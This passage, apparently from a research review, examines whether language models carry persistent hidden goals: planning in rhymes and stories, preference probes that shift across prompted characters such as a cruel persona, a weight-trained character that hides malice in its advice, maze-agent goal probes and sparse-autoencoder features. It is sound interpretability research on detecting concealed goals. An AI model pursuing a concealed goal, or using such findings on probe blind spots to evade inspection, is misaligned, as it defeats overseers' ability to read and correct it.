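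Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network stores its routes in particular channels of its memory and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles create negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other. Wiping the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because wiping 37 route channels chosen at random still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

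This network has candidate routes, competition between them and a target, so it is the strongest example of internal search among these examples. It is also recurrent. It runs the same layers several times before each move, so it can reuse its weights in a way that a transformer can't. Its training rewarded the same outcome in every level, whereas pretraining on text rewards good predictions of many people who want different things.

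Researchers may know what a search is looking for and still be unable to predict what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Leela's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favored safe play, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

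This makes it harder to infer a model's goal from its search, because a researcher who examined only the search would have missed the preference for safety. That preference acts after the look-ahead rather than serving as its target, and it pushes the same way in many different positions, much as the hidden goal did with the different mayors. Sandmann and colleagues attribute it to habits that made sense in most training games but fail in these puzzles, and it need not be called a goal.

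### Preparing for later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains why a language model might prepare for tokens beyond the next one, even though training scores each prediction separately. The model's computation at token 50 can draw on its activations at token 10, so training to reduce the loss at token 50 also adjusts the computation at token 10. The model might learn to compute something at token 10 that doesn't help predict token 11 but is useful later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the features that help predict token 11 may also happen to help later, in which case they call them breadcrumbs.

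To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", so that later losses didn't influence the training of earlier computations. A myopic model can still use the results of its earlier computations, but it isn't trained to make those results useful later. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching is useful. The model receives a series of random numbers. After each number x, the correct answer is sometimes x and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small transformer can do this if it calculates sin(10x) as each number arrives and stores the result. When the task called for the sum 30 per cent of the time, the normalised loss was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic model. A model that always answered zero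 would have had a loss of 1.26.

On ordinary text, myopic training did only slightly worse than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on text prediction alone. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could use only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of the earlier text, (5.33 − 3.40)/(5.33 − 3.28), without any pre-caching. They also continued training Pythia base models in both ways, and found that pre-caching became more important as the models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

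All of these were base models, so this is the most direct evidence on the question, though even the largest is small by current standards. It shows that the models prepare for later predictions, which is very different from having a goal. Such preparation is even compatible with what Hubinger and colleagues call myopia. A model that calculates sin(10x) early makes its later predictions more accurate without changing its current one, whereas a model with a goal about the text, like the one that turns a story into a chant, would distort its current prediction.

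How far ahead a model prepares depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on path-finding problems, the activations held a good deal of information about later steps in the path. On data generated from a formal grammar, information about what came later faded steadily with distance.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of one line restricts the last word of the next. The best-known result comes from a 2025 study of the post-trained model Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe it in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyming word and shaped the words that led up to it. Intervening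 on representations of this kind changed both.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write preceding text that makes the word fit. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it could write "is" without representing the city, so this would be forward planning only.

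They looked for both kinds in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned and therefore post-trained. One test found backward planning over a distance of one word. It used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Ablating the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. In cases that the models had got wrong, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely, whereas multiplying randomly chosen features did not.

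Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before the rhyme made it no easier to reach than the words they had written without the intervention, so there was little sign of backward planning.

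Hanna and Ameisen tested only the outputs of the base versions of Qwen-3. The base models did slightly better than the instruction-tuned models at choosing "an", but worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a subtraction. They can evidently handle the simpler "an" case, but the experiment doesn't show how.

Base models may also plan less because of how they are trained. In pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still gets "an" from the training document and can then predict "accountant". A model that learns from its own output, as in some reinforcement learning, must continue from the "a" it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such models may face more pressure to plan. If they are right, the "rabbit" planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is weak evidence about planning in its base model.

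Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They don't say whether these were base or instruction-tuned versions, so their results can't be assigned to either. In one example, they took a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" and patched in activations from the same line ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching only the line break, before the second line had begun, made 63 per cent of completions rhyme with the new word. Patching just five attention heads there reproduced about 90 per cent of that effect, while patching random sets of heads had no effect.

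In the other 13 models, patching the line break had almost no effect. Yet probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models too. Those models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself, which is consistent with the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen saw in Qwen-3. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would have had evidence of planning in all three families.

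Hanna and Ameisen had the same problem when they asked instruction-tuned models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when they replaced every layer's activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models wrote the second animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

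### Planning a story

A goal is more likely to be about a story's events than its rhymes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another model picked out 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world.

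Probes could use the activations at the end of one event to predict the types of at least the next four events better than base rates would. But the probes may only be detecting what the text so far implies. If two sisters have fallen out, for example, a reader can guess that their relationship will change again. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far. The probes outperformed these predictors only for the next event.

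They also steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct along the probe's direction for changes between characters. At one strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. The same method failed on Gemma-4-31B, even though the probe had worked well on that model. Steering either way at higher strengths lowered the share and made the writing incoherent. Because the researchers applied the steering from the first word of the story to the last, the OLMo result shows only that the direction can influence a plot, not that the model uses it to plan one.

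### Where the target comes from

These experiments found representations of a coming word or event in language models, but none showed a model comparing several candidates, as the Sokoban network does with its routes. It is therefore doubtful whether any language models search. Even if some do, it wouldn't follow that they have objectives of their own, because the text can supply the objective that a search needs.

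In the rhyme experiments, the target clearly came from the prompt. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations for "fright" with those for "fear", the target changed from a rhyme for the first word to a rhyme for the second. If the model had already had the target before reading the prompt, changing a word in the prompt would not have changed the target. The target "accountant" also came from the prompt, since the sentence describes an accountant's job. One would expect a model that represents only characters and their settings to plan this way when one of the characters is a poet.

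The chess network Leela favors the winning move even in a position from a game between two beginners, because training fixed its target and no position can change it. A base model that reads the record of the same game should predict what a beginner would play, blunders included. The question is whether a base model also has a target fixed by training, alongside the targets it takes from the text.

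Couplets could help answer this question, because the first line determines the rhyme's sound but not the rhyming word. Suppose a poem begins "The mayor sat up late to weigh the plans", and people who write such poems are equally likely to continue with "and built a library for Dickens fans" or "and laid a car park for the traders' vans".

A researcher would first look at the line break for representations of both "fans" and "vans", before the model has written either. Finding both, along with an internal quantity that changes which word the model picks when the researcher alters it, would be evidence of search under the 2019 definition. It would not show whether the target came from the text or from the model itself. To test that, the researcher would have to change everything the text contributes, including the mayor's tastes, the supposed poet and the rhyme itself. A target set by the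 text would change too, but if the target were the model's own, the model would keep favoring whichever word led to a library. That word might be "fans" in this couplet, "books" in one that rhymed with "looks", and a word that isn't part of any rhyme in a newspaper report.

The researcher would still have to rule out a habit and a base rate as explanations, as in the earlier stories about mayors. The words before the rhyme should also change to prepare for the library. Hanna and Ameisen mostly failed to find this kind of backward planning in couplets.

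Such a target might account for very little of the search, with nearly all of the visible planning still serving the text. NicholasKees and janus measure a search in bits, where picking one candidate out of 2ᴺ takes N bits. Suppose 32,768 words (2¹⁵) could end a line and 64 of them (2⁶) have the right sound. The rhyme then accounts for 9 of the 15 bits needed to pick a word, and the grammar and subject account for most of the rest. A hidden goal that raised the share of poems with the library from 50 to 62 per cent would add about 0.04 bits, measured by relative entropy (0.62 log₂ 1.24 + 0.38 log₂ 0.76).

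Experiments of the current size could easily miss a 12-point leaning. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, and their 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemma-3-27B runs from 48 to 78 per cent. That interval is narrow enough to show that the line break matters in that model, but too wide to detect a 12-point shift.

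## What do probes for preferences find when the character changes?

In the rhyme experiments, probes could read an upcoming word from places where changing the activations had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Probes for preferences can mislead in the same way. Another problem is that a preference they find may belong to whichever character the model is writing at the time. Researchers have tested this by training a probe on one character's choices and using it on another's.

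### Fitting a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. For activations x, its prediction is

ŷ = w · x + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers collect activations for many texts whose correct value y they already know, then choose w and b to make the squared errors small. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, x has 5,376 entries, so a probe trained on 4,000 texts has more weights than examples and could fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore add a penalty, α‖w‖², that discourages large weights (this is called ridge regression), and they judge the probe on held-out texts that played no part in training it.

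A probe that does well on held-out texts has found real information, but the network may not use it. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that outputs the sum of three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third holds k. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to zero wouldn't affect the output, which is copied from the second.

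Trained networks store unused information too. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes of small networks trained on artificial tasks recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise that couldn't help with the task. The probes did less well on networks with less capacity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that edited or removed what a probe had found. Some found that the model used the information, while others found that it didn't always. More flexible probes don't solve this problem, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that they can score well by exploiting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating a probe's result only as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening on the model.

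### Whose beliefs does a probe read?

Researchers ran into the problem of characters earlier, when they tried to find out what models know. A method called contrast-consistent search looks for knowledge without any labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", makes one text that answers yes (x⁺) and one that answers no (x⁻), and trains a probe p to give each a probability. For each question, training minimises

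[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. The researchers hoped that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups is just as consistent as sorting them by their correct answers. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the probe's training loss would then be zero for every question.

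Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews that were each followed by a randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". They also told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the sentiment of the review poorly. The pattern was similar in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, but the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion more emphatically.

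In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes had to predict the answer to each new example before she gave it. On company texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla predicted her wrong answer, though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The simpler methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

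Farquhar and colleagues add that they can't be sure they found Alice's opinion. In the film experiment, the probe might only be detecting whether Alice's verdict and the answer at the end of the text are the same word. Either way, it wasn't detecting the model's knowledge of the review. A search for consistent preferences would face the same difficulty, because characters have them too. David, for example, spends months pursuing a vice-president's job and would pass most tests of consistency.

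Training probes on labels avoids part of the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained on the correct answers worked well in all their experiments. But such probes can still fail when the model's role changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the post-trained version of Gemma-3-27B to separate true from false answers to simple factual questions. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. On questions about consciousness, the probes' scores reversed, so answers they had scored as false now scored as true. When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

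Scripts written by other models had similar effects, so the effect didn't depend on Gemma having written the conversation. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less, even one about a language model that gains consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts more when the text gives it a role than when it has only told a story. That may not be true of base models, which have no Assistant character to stay in while telling a story. The changes were somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter one.

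Scores for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly constant throughout. A conscious AI and an ordinary one would give the same answers to such questions, so the constant scores don't show that these are the model's own beliefs. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day", a role that requires wrong answers to these questions, the scores from a simpler version of the probe reversed on general facts too.

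### Turning choices into numbers

A probe for preferences needs labels, and a model's choices can supply them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders to average out any bias towards the first option. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it. In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

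P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is one unit better than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems of their own. Their leading examples, such as GPT-4o, are post-trained assistants, so the utilities may belong to the Assistant character rather than the underlying model. They also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect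 this is because their pretraining data overlaps. If so, the similarity could come from what people commonly write about the options, which a predictor with no goals would also learn.

Consistent answers may also have little to do with what a model tries to achieve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven instruction-tuned models, and the utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome chose the entry written for the model's preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since the entries they wrote when urged to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.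 The outcome did have some effect, because the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

A utility function fitted to a model's answers about its preferences may not be a goal in the sense that matters here, because a goal should also affect what the model does when nobody asks what it prefers.

### One probe and seven characters

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* grew into a larger study based on what models choose to do, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of a prompt containing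 only that task. Because the prompt included no competing task, the probe had to predict how much the model would favor the task in general.

Gilg and colleagues used post-trained versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They first tested the probes with no character specified, so each model responded as the Assistant. Predicted and actual utilities on held-out tasks had a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when they tested the probes on a topic left out of training. Probes trained on a separate model's embeddings, which summarise what a text says, did worse. The Gemma and Qwen probes therefore seem to capture more than which topics the Assistant likes.

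A better check is to keep the task the same and change the character doing it. In one experiment, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether the character was fascinated or bored by a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task on that subject changed most in score out of 50 tasks. Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma a character named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The probe scored completed harmful tasks 4.52 points below similar harmless ones for the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them for Kross. The embedding probe, given the same conversations, still scored the harmful tasks lower. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed for Kross but didn't reverse.

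Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the direction could control Gemma's choices. While the model read a pair of tasks, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting shown, 6 per cent of the typical size of the activations, the probability of choosing a given task went from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, depending on which task received the addition. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose that setting after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss.

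However, removing this direction from Gemma's activations left the model's choice unchanged in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices than that. The simplest explanation the researchers offer is that the choice depends on many directions and the probe's is only one of them. They also suggest that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but that fits poorly with the effect of the random removals. Steering hardly worked in Qwen, even though the probe predicted preferences better there than in Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering changed the probability of a choice by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma.

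The main experiment used the Assistant and six other characters on Gemma: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Aura (an AI that believes it has experiences), and Kross. Kross's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that only predicted what the Assistant likes should do worse than chance on him. When the Assistant's probe was applied to the activations while Gemma played Kross, its predictions correlated with his utilities at 0.24. In all 42 combinations of a training character and a different test character, the probe predicted the test character's utilities better than the training character's utilities did. Steering along the Assistant's direction moved the average probability of a choice from about 5 to 95 per cent, and it worked on all six other characters.

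The direction seems to represent something like "what the current character would favor". When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along it during open-ended questions, a judge rated Kross as more evil, while the Assistant's evil rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

The result for Kross is the least certain of these. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a correlation of −0.16 for the same character, using a different sample of tasks and a neighbouring token. In that paper, a probe trained on another villain predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of 0.68. Some sharing between characters therefore seems real, but the amount measured for a character so unlike the Assistant depends on details of the method.

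### Testing for one agent beneath the characters

Characters could share the machinery that represents preferences without sharing a goal, so Gilg and colleagues asked whether their probes were detecting one agent beneath all the characters. Suppose they train a probe on the mathematician's choices and apply it while Gemma plays the slacker. If the two characters represent their preferences in exactly the same way, the probe's predictions should match the slacker's utilities. If the probe is tied to the character it was trained on, its predictions should lean towards the mathematician's utilities. If every character is a mask, as Gilg and colleagues interpret that view for this test, the predictions should lean towards the Assistant's.

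They measured this with partial correlations. They fitted a straight line from the slacker's utilities to the probe's predictions, and another to the mathematician's utilities, then correlated what the two fits left unexplained. They did the same with the Assistant's utilities in place of the mathematician's. Over 30 pairs of characters, none of them the Assistant, the average partial correlation was 0.67 with the character the probe was trained on and 0.29 with the Assistant.

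The 0.29 could still reflect a pull towards the Assistant, so the researchers also removed what the training character's utilities could explain and compared the remainder with each of the seven characters. The Assistant came second, behind the mathematician and about level with Aura and the strategist, so there was no special pull towards it. Only Kross had a negative result.

This is good evidence that Gemma's characters are not all the Assistant playing different roles, but much weaker evidence against a persistent goal. The shoggoth that Marks and colleagues describe has inscrutable goals, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the Assistant's.

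A hidden goal could go undetected. Suppose each character's utilities are the sum of its own tastes and a shared goal that accounts for 5 per cent of the variance, and that the characters' own tastes are unrelated to the goal and to one another. A probe that read only the shared goal would have a partial correlation of √(0.05/1.05), or about 0.22, with both the training character and the Assistant. The actual figures of 0.67 and 0.29 rule that out. But Gilg and colleagues trained each probe to predict one character's utilities, and 95 per cent of the variance in those would come from the character's own tastes. The probe should therefore resemble its training character most whether or not the hidden goal exists.

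If the slacker's utilities contain the shared goal that the search is meant to find, the partial correlations also remove part of that goal. Gilg and colleagues use these correlations to rule out that the probe simply measures how good a task is in general, but a persistent goal that influenced every character's choices would look just like general goodness.

Kross and the Assistant could also share a small goal despite their conflicting preferences. If that goal accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in their utilities and their own tastes correlated at −0.21, their utilities would correlate at about −0.15 (0.05 + 0.95 × (−0.21)). The utilities alone can't show whether they share such a goal, because nobody has an independent measure of how strongly a sadist's tastes should conflict with an assistant's.

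The last check compares the remainder only with the seven characters whose utilities the researchers had measured, so it would miss a goal unlike any of theirs. Researchers could use the existing data for a broader test. For every pair, they could remove what both characters' utilities explain and check whether the remaining errors agree across pairs. If the probes overrated the same tasks regardless of the character, the activations would contain something shared that belonged to none of the seven. It might be something as simple as prompt length, but researchers could read those tasks and form a hypothesis.

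The six characters besides the Assistant also came only from prompts, all given to one post-trained model. When Gilg and colleagues instead trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, probes hardly transferred. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the Assistant's, although each worked well on its own character (0.94 and 0.71). If the two characters shared a large underlying goal, the probes should have transferred somewhat, unless the additional training had changed that goal too.

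But results for weight-trained characters differ between models. In a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the Assistant's probe predicted the preferences of such characters, including one trained to hide malice in its advice, better than the Assistant's own utilities did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fit all their characters' preferences into the same space while larger ones keep them apart. If that is right, the sharing in Gemma is weak evidence about the largest models.

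### Running the test on a base model

The only base-model result comes from the project's earlier report. Probes trained on the base version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.63 at predicting the post-trained model's preferences on unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.82 for the post-trained version and 0.35 for a simple text embedding. The base model made no choices of its own, so the result shows only that its activations contain information that helps to predict what the Assistant will like.

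The report gives two explanations. The base model may represent what the current character values, and post-training may reuse that representation for the Assistant. Or the base model may contain only detailed descriptions that correlate with the Assistant's preferences, much as a representation of "this leads to food" would correlate with what a hungry animal wants. The second explanation became more plausible when Gilg, commenting as gilg_oscar, reported that a stronger text embedding did almost as well as the base model. He had also read the base model's activations at the last token of the prompt and the post-trained model's at a marker between turns, so part of the difference between the two models may come from the token positions he used.

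A proper test would need choices from the base model itself. A base model can't follow an instruction to pick a task, but it can continue a document in which somebody picks one. The document might be a form on which a retired judge ticks box A to mend a fence or box B to visit her sister. The researcher would measure the probability the model gives each letter, repeat the test with the options swapped, and average the results. Without the letters, the model might favor an option just because its wording is common.

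Repeating this with several hundred options and a few dozen very different characters would give a set of utilities for each character. Gilg and colleagues concentrated on how the characters differ. A researcher looking for a persistent goal would also average each option's utility across all the characters, because a shared goal would show up in that average. A probe could be trained to predict the average for half of the characters, then tested on the other half and on documents with no character, such as a newspaper's list of planned events.

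Most of that average would come from tastes that nearly everyone shares, so the researcher would also have to vary what the document implies about its writers, as in the stories about mayors. Finally, ablating the shared direction should shift every character's choices the same way. In Gemma, ablating a direction that steered choices almost perfectly did not have this effect, so this test could easily fail even if the goal existed.

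### Probing an agent for its goal

Another approach is to start with a known goal and test whether the model's activations represent it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the post-trained reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B in a maze drawn in text, told it to reach a goal square and let it reason before each move. They trained probes to predict what each square contained, using the model's activations from before that reasoning.

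A linear probe got only 39 per cent of squares right on 11-by-11 grids, while a small neural network got 76 per cent. The network's best guess for the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average, but it handled walls poorly. After the language model had reasoned, overall accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, and the goal became harder to locate.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to interpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often moving towards the goal but using an inaccurate map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves often shorten the route across an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

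Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the next ten moves at once. The best probe got the first move right 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. The probe on those activations got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. They suggest that reasoning narrows the model's focus from the route to the next step.

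It is less clear that the model uses the information these probes detect. The researchers moved the goal in an altered copy of the maze and patched the resulting activations into the original run. Patching one layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once at the tokens describing the maze or at those just before the move.

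The prompt supplied the goal in all these mazes, so finding it inside the model is like finding a planned rhyme. In a side experiment closer to the search for a persistent goal, Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing. The model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up 67 per cent of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

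That pull towards the key came from training and competed with the goal in the prompt, but it could be a habit of continuing stories about mazes in the usual way. Changing the character would help to distinguish such a habit from a goal. A base model could continue the diaries of a treasure hunter, a postman late with a parcel, and a prisoner who has sworn never to touch a key again. An association with games should weaken when the story gives the key a different meaning, but a goal of the model's own should still draw even the prisoner towards the key.

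## What do learned features and directions show before and after post-training?

Sparse autoencoders don't need a target to predict, unlike the probes in the preference and maze experiments. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to compare a base model with its post-trained version entry by entry and see at which stage an entry that looks like a goal first appears.

### How the dictionary is learned

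A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) writes the encoder as

f(x) = σ(xW + b)

where x is the list of activations at one token, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a function that never gives a negative result. The output f has one entry per feature, which says how active that feature is, and it is much longer than x. The decoder turns f back into an approximate copy of x, using the weighted sum of directions plus a bias term given earlier.

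*Follow the Features* (2026) gives the usual training loss, with E for the encoder and D for the decoder:

loss = ‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α Σ |E(x)ᵢ|

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second adds up the activity of all the features, and α sets how heavily training penalises it. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to match anything a person could name.

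A single feature illustrates the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the activations contain an amount r of some concept, and the feature for that concept has a direction of length one. If the feature's activity is a, the concept contributes (r − a)² + αa to the loss, which is smallest when a = r − α/2. With α = 1, a concept of strength 3 gets an activity of 2.5, so its reconstruction is slightly too weak. A concept of strength 0.4 gets no activity, because any activity would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

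Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features, but they can also leave out a weak signal. The dictionary could therefore miss a goal that slightly influenced every choice, even if the goal's signal varied enough between prompts to stay out of the bias term.

Dictionaries are too long to read by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to explain what they have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to score these explanations. Researchers mark words in a set of passages. In some passages the feature was active on the marked words, and in others it wasn't. A language model then tries to pick out the correctly marked passages using only the explanation.

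### A feature about goals

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, includes one automatically labelled "goal or purpose". It comes from layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and is one of 131,072 features in its dictionary. The words it promotes most strongly are "goal", "objectives", "Agenda" and "objective", but "thyroid" is also in the top ten, so the label fits only roughly.

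This feature probably helps the model write about goals, but that doesn't make it a goal. In a story about David wanting the vice-presidency, the feature could help the model predict the word "goal" after "David's real". It could do the same if David only wanted to retire, so it doesn't favor either outcome. A persistent goal of getting libraries built would promote different words in different texts, such as "library" in a council's minutes and "bequest" in a story about a rich widow, and might never promote the word "goal". The feature is active on 0.12 per cent of tokens, as one would expect of a topic that comes up occasionally.

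A readable label may not even show that the network has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave the trained network fresh noise in place of a consistent representation of each word, so easy scoring alone does not explain the result. One explanation they consider is that text itself is sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and that a random network preserves much of this structure.

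The random networks' features were simpler, however, and mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature active only on the word "goal" is therefore weaker evidence of anything learned than one active throughout long passages that share few words. Successful steering with a feature is stronger evidence still, because a random network has no sensible output to steer.

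### Features that outlast post-training

A dictionary of features learned from the base model would work poorly on the post-trained model if post-training rebuilt the model's concepts from scratch. Researchers test this by replacing the post-trained model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a LessWrong post from 2024, found that in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well on the post-trained model as one trained on that model. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, and on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the beginning of a text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left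 to right. The base SAE behaved like one trained on the instruction-tuned model, except in the deepest layer.

These tests show that the two models share most of their concepts. The tests provide little evidence about how each model uses those concepts. A small goal could appear or disappear during post-training and barely change the average loss on ordinary text.

Directions for character traits also appear before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from checkpoints of a base model and used them to steer its post-trained versions. The directions appeared early in pretraining, in an order that depended on how common and how simple each trait was in the training text. Directions from some checkpoints that wrote poorly steered as strongly as later ones. The order suggests that the model learns these traits from examples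 of characters who have them. There is no obvious reason for a goal of the model's own to follow that pattern.

### The toxic persona

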